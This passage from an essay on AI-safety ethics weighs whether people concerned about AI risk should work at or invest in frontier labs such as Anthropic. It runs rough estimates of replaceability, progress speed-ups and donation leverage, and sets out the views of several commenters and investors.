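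Jobs are as hard to classify as safety or capabilities as research is. A commenter who defended the job board conceded that some of the listed roles, such as one in alignment fine-tuning, seemed likely to help only by making Anthropic more powerful. Ellen adds that a company can hire somebody for safety and later move them to capabilities or product work. An applicant can find out what they would work on in the first year, but has to trust the company about what comes after.

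Others apply the premise to the whole company and hold that nobody should help a frontier lab at all. Some of Soares's readers took this strict view to cover even building web pages at OpenAI. It spares people from estimating the effects of their own jobs, about which they are likely to be biased, but it also rules out working as a security engineer to protect dangerous models from theft.

A LessWrong commenter argued the opposite, that people who worry about AI should take capabilities jobs. If they all refuse, he wrote, the main effect is that the people building AI care less about its risks, and slower progress is a smaller effect. He thought many people overvalue small delays.

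Figures from earlier in the debate allow a rough test of his argument. Suppose worried people make up a tenth of capabilities researchers, they all leave, and nobody replaces them. Christiano guessed that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by 3%, so losing this group would slow it by about 3%. Over Gan's 18 months, that would delay the endpoint by 0.6 months and remove between 3% and 4% of the total hazard. So they should stay only if their presence makes AI at least that much safer. If the labs replace half of them, this threshold falls to a little under 2%.

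That isn't a high bar for a tenth of the workforce if they can influence how their employers build and release models, but it is quite high if they write efficient training code and have no say in anything else. The comparison also leaves out what they would do if they left. Leaving would look better if they went into safety research.

Some critics think that even safety jobs at a lab do harm. A safety researcher may make a product easier to sell, as RLHF did, or solve the visible problems that would have made leaders hesitate. Ellen also thinks that safety teams make their employers seem more respectable, and complains that these teams made safety appear to be catching up while their colleagues scaled the models. These critics reject the half of the premise that safety progress is good, at least for work inside a company that will use the results to go faster.

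One commenter replied by estimating yearly investment in AI at more than $600 billion and spending on AI safety at less than $0.2 billion. On those figures, a million dollars of work adds 3,000 times as much to safety, proportionally, as it does to capabilities, so he thought that anyone doing alignment research at all should have a clear conscience. The calculation is too reassuring, because the safety figure may leave out some of what labs spend internally, and a single idea like RLHF can matter far more than its budget suggests. Even so, it shifts the burden of proof to critics, who have to point to some unusually large side effect to show that an ordinary safety job does harm.

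People also disagree about whether to cooperate with labs at all. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners were one friendly community and went to the same parties. He thought this arrangement made some sense because the leaders of the top labs took the danger more seriously than their likely successors, and fighting them might only hand the lead to companies or countries that took it less seriously. Ellen concedes part of this, writing that if the safety community had refused to support Anthropic at the start, it would have alienated the founders and lost its influence over them.

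For some people, these calculations don't settle the matter. One commenter on Ellen's essay had been on the edge of the community that produced Anthropic, and was relieved that he had never become involved in what he now saw as something very ugly. Someone who feels this way may accept that another engineer would have taken the job and still refuse it because they object to taking part in a wrong. Estimates of how easily they would be replaced can't refute that objection.

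### Whether to invest in one

Investors face a simpler version of the problem, because money is easier to replace than people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he thought AI was a threat. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By then he thought the plan had failed, because people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting on it in public.

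When Ellen criticised Anthropic's early backers, Tallinn defended a different policy, roughly that of investing in AI and spending the profits on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic instead. He also argued that being richer lets him donate more, and that his donations are most needed if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most.

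The first point matters most. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million, 90% of which other investors would have supplied anyway. The company has $100,000 more than it otherwise would. If the shares rise a hundredfold and the investor gives the profit to safety research, the donation is almost a thousand times as large as the extra funding. Anthropic's valuation rose from $1 billion when the first investors bought shares to $170 billion in a round it was planning by 2025, although later share issues will have diluted their gains. Ellen accepted that the company could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars without its safety-minded backers.

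Tallinn's two defences are hard to reconcile, however. If his money only replaced somebody else's, it added little to capabilities, and it can have done good only through his influence on the company or his donations. He says his influence failed, and he admits that he may not be able to sell shares in a private company to fund donations before the danger arrives. Anthropic's stock market listing should make its shares easier to sell.

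Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that its founders were likely to be careful enough. He also expected that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn said the worry about signalling had made him hesitate too, and that Anthropic's choice of investors might have helped it recruit. An endorsement is harder to replace than money, because investment from a venture capitalist would not have shown worried engineers that people they trusted approved of the company.

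People in the same circles also advise against ever investing in an AI company that might be short of money. This follows from the premise, since extra money speeds up capabilities only if the company couldn't have raised it elsewhere. By that rule, buying Anthropic's shares on the stock market today is fairly harmless because the money goes to the seller, but an early investment in a struggling new lab could do real damage even if the investor planned to give all the profit to safety research.
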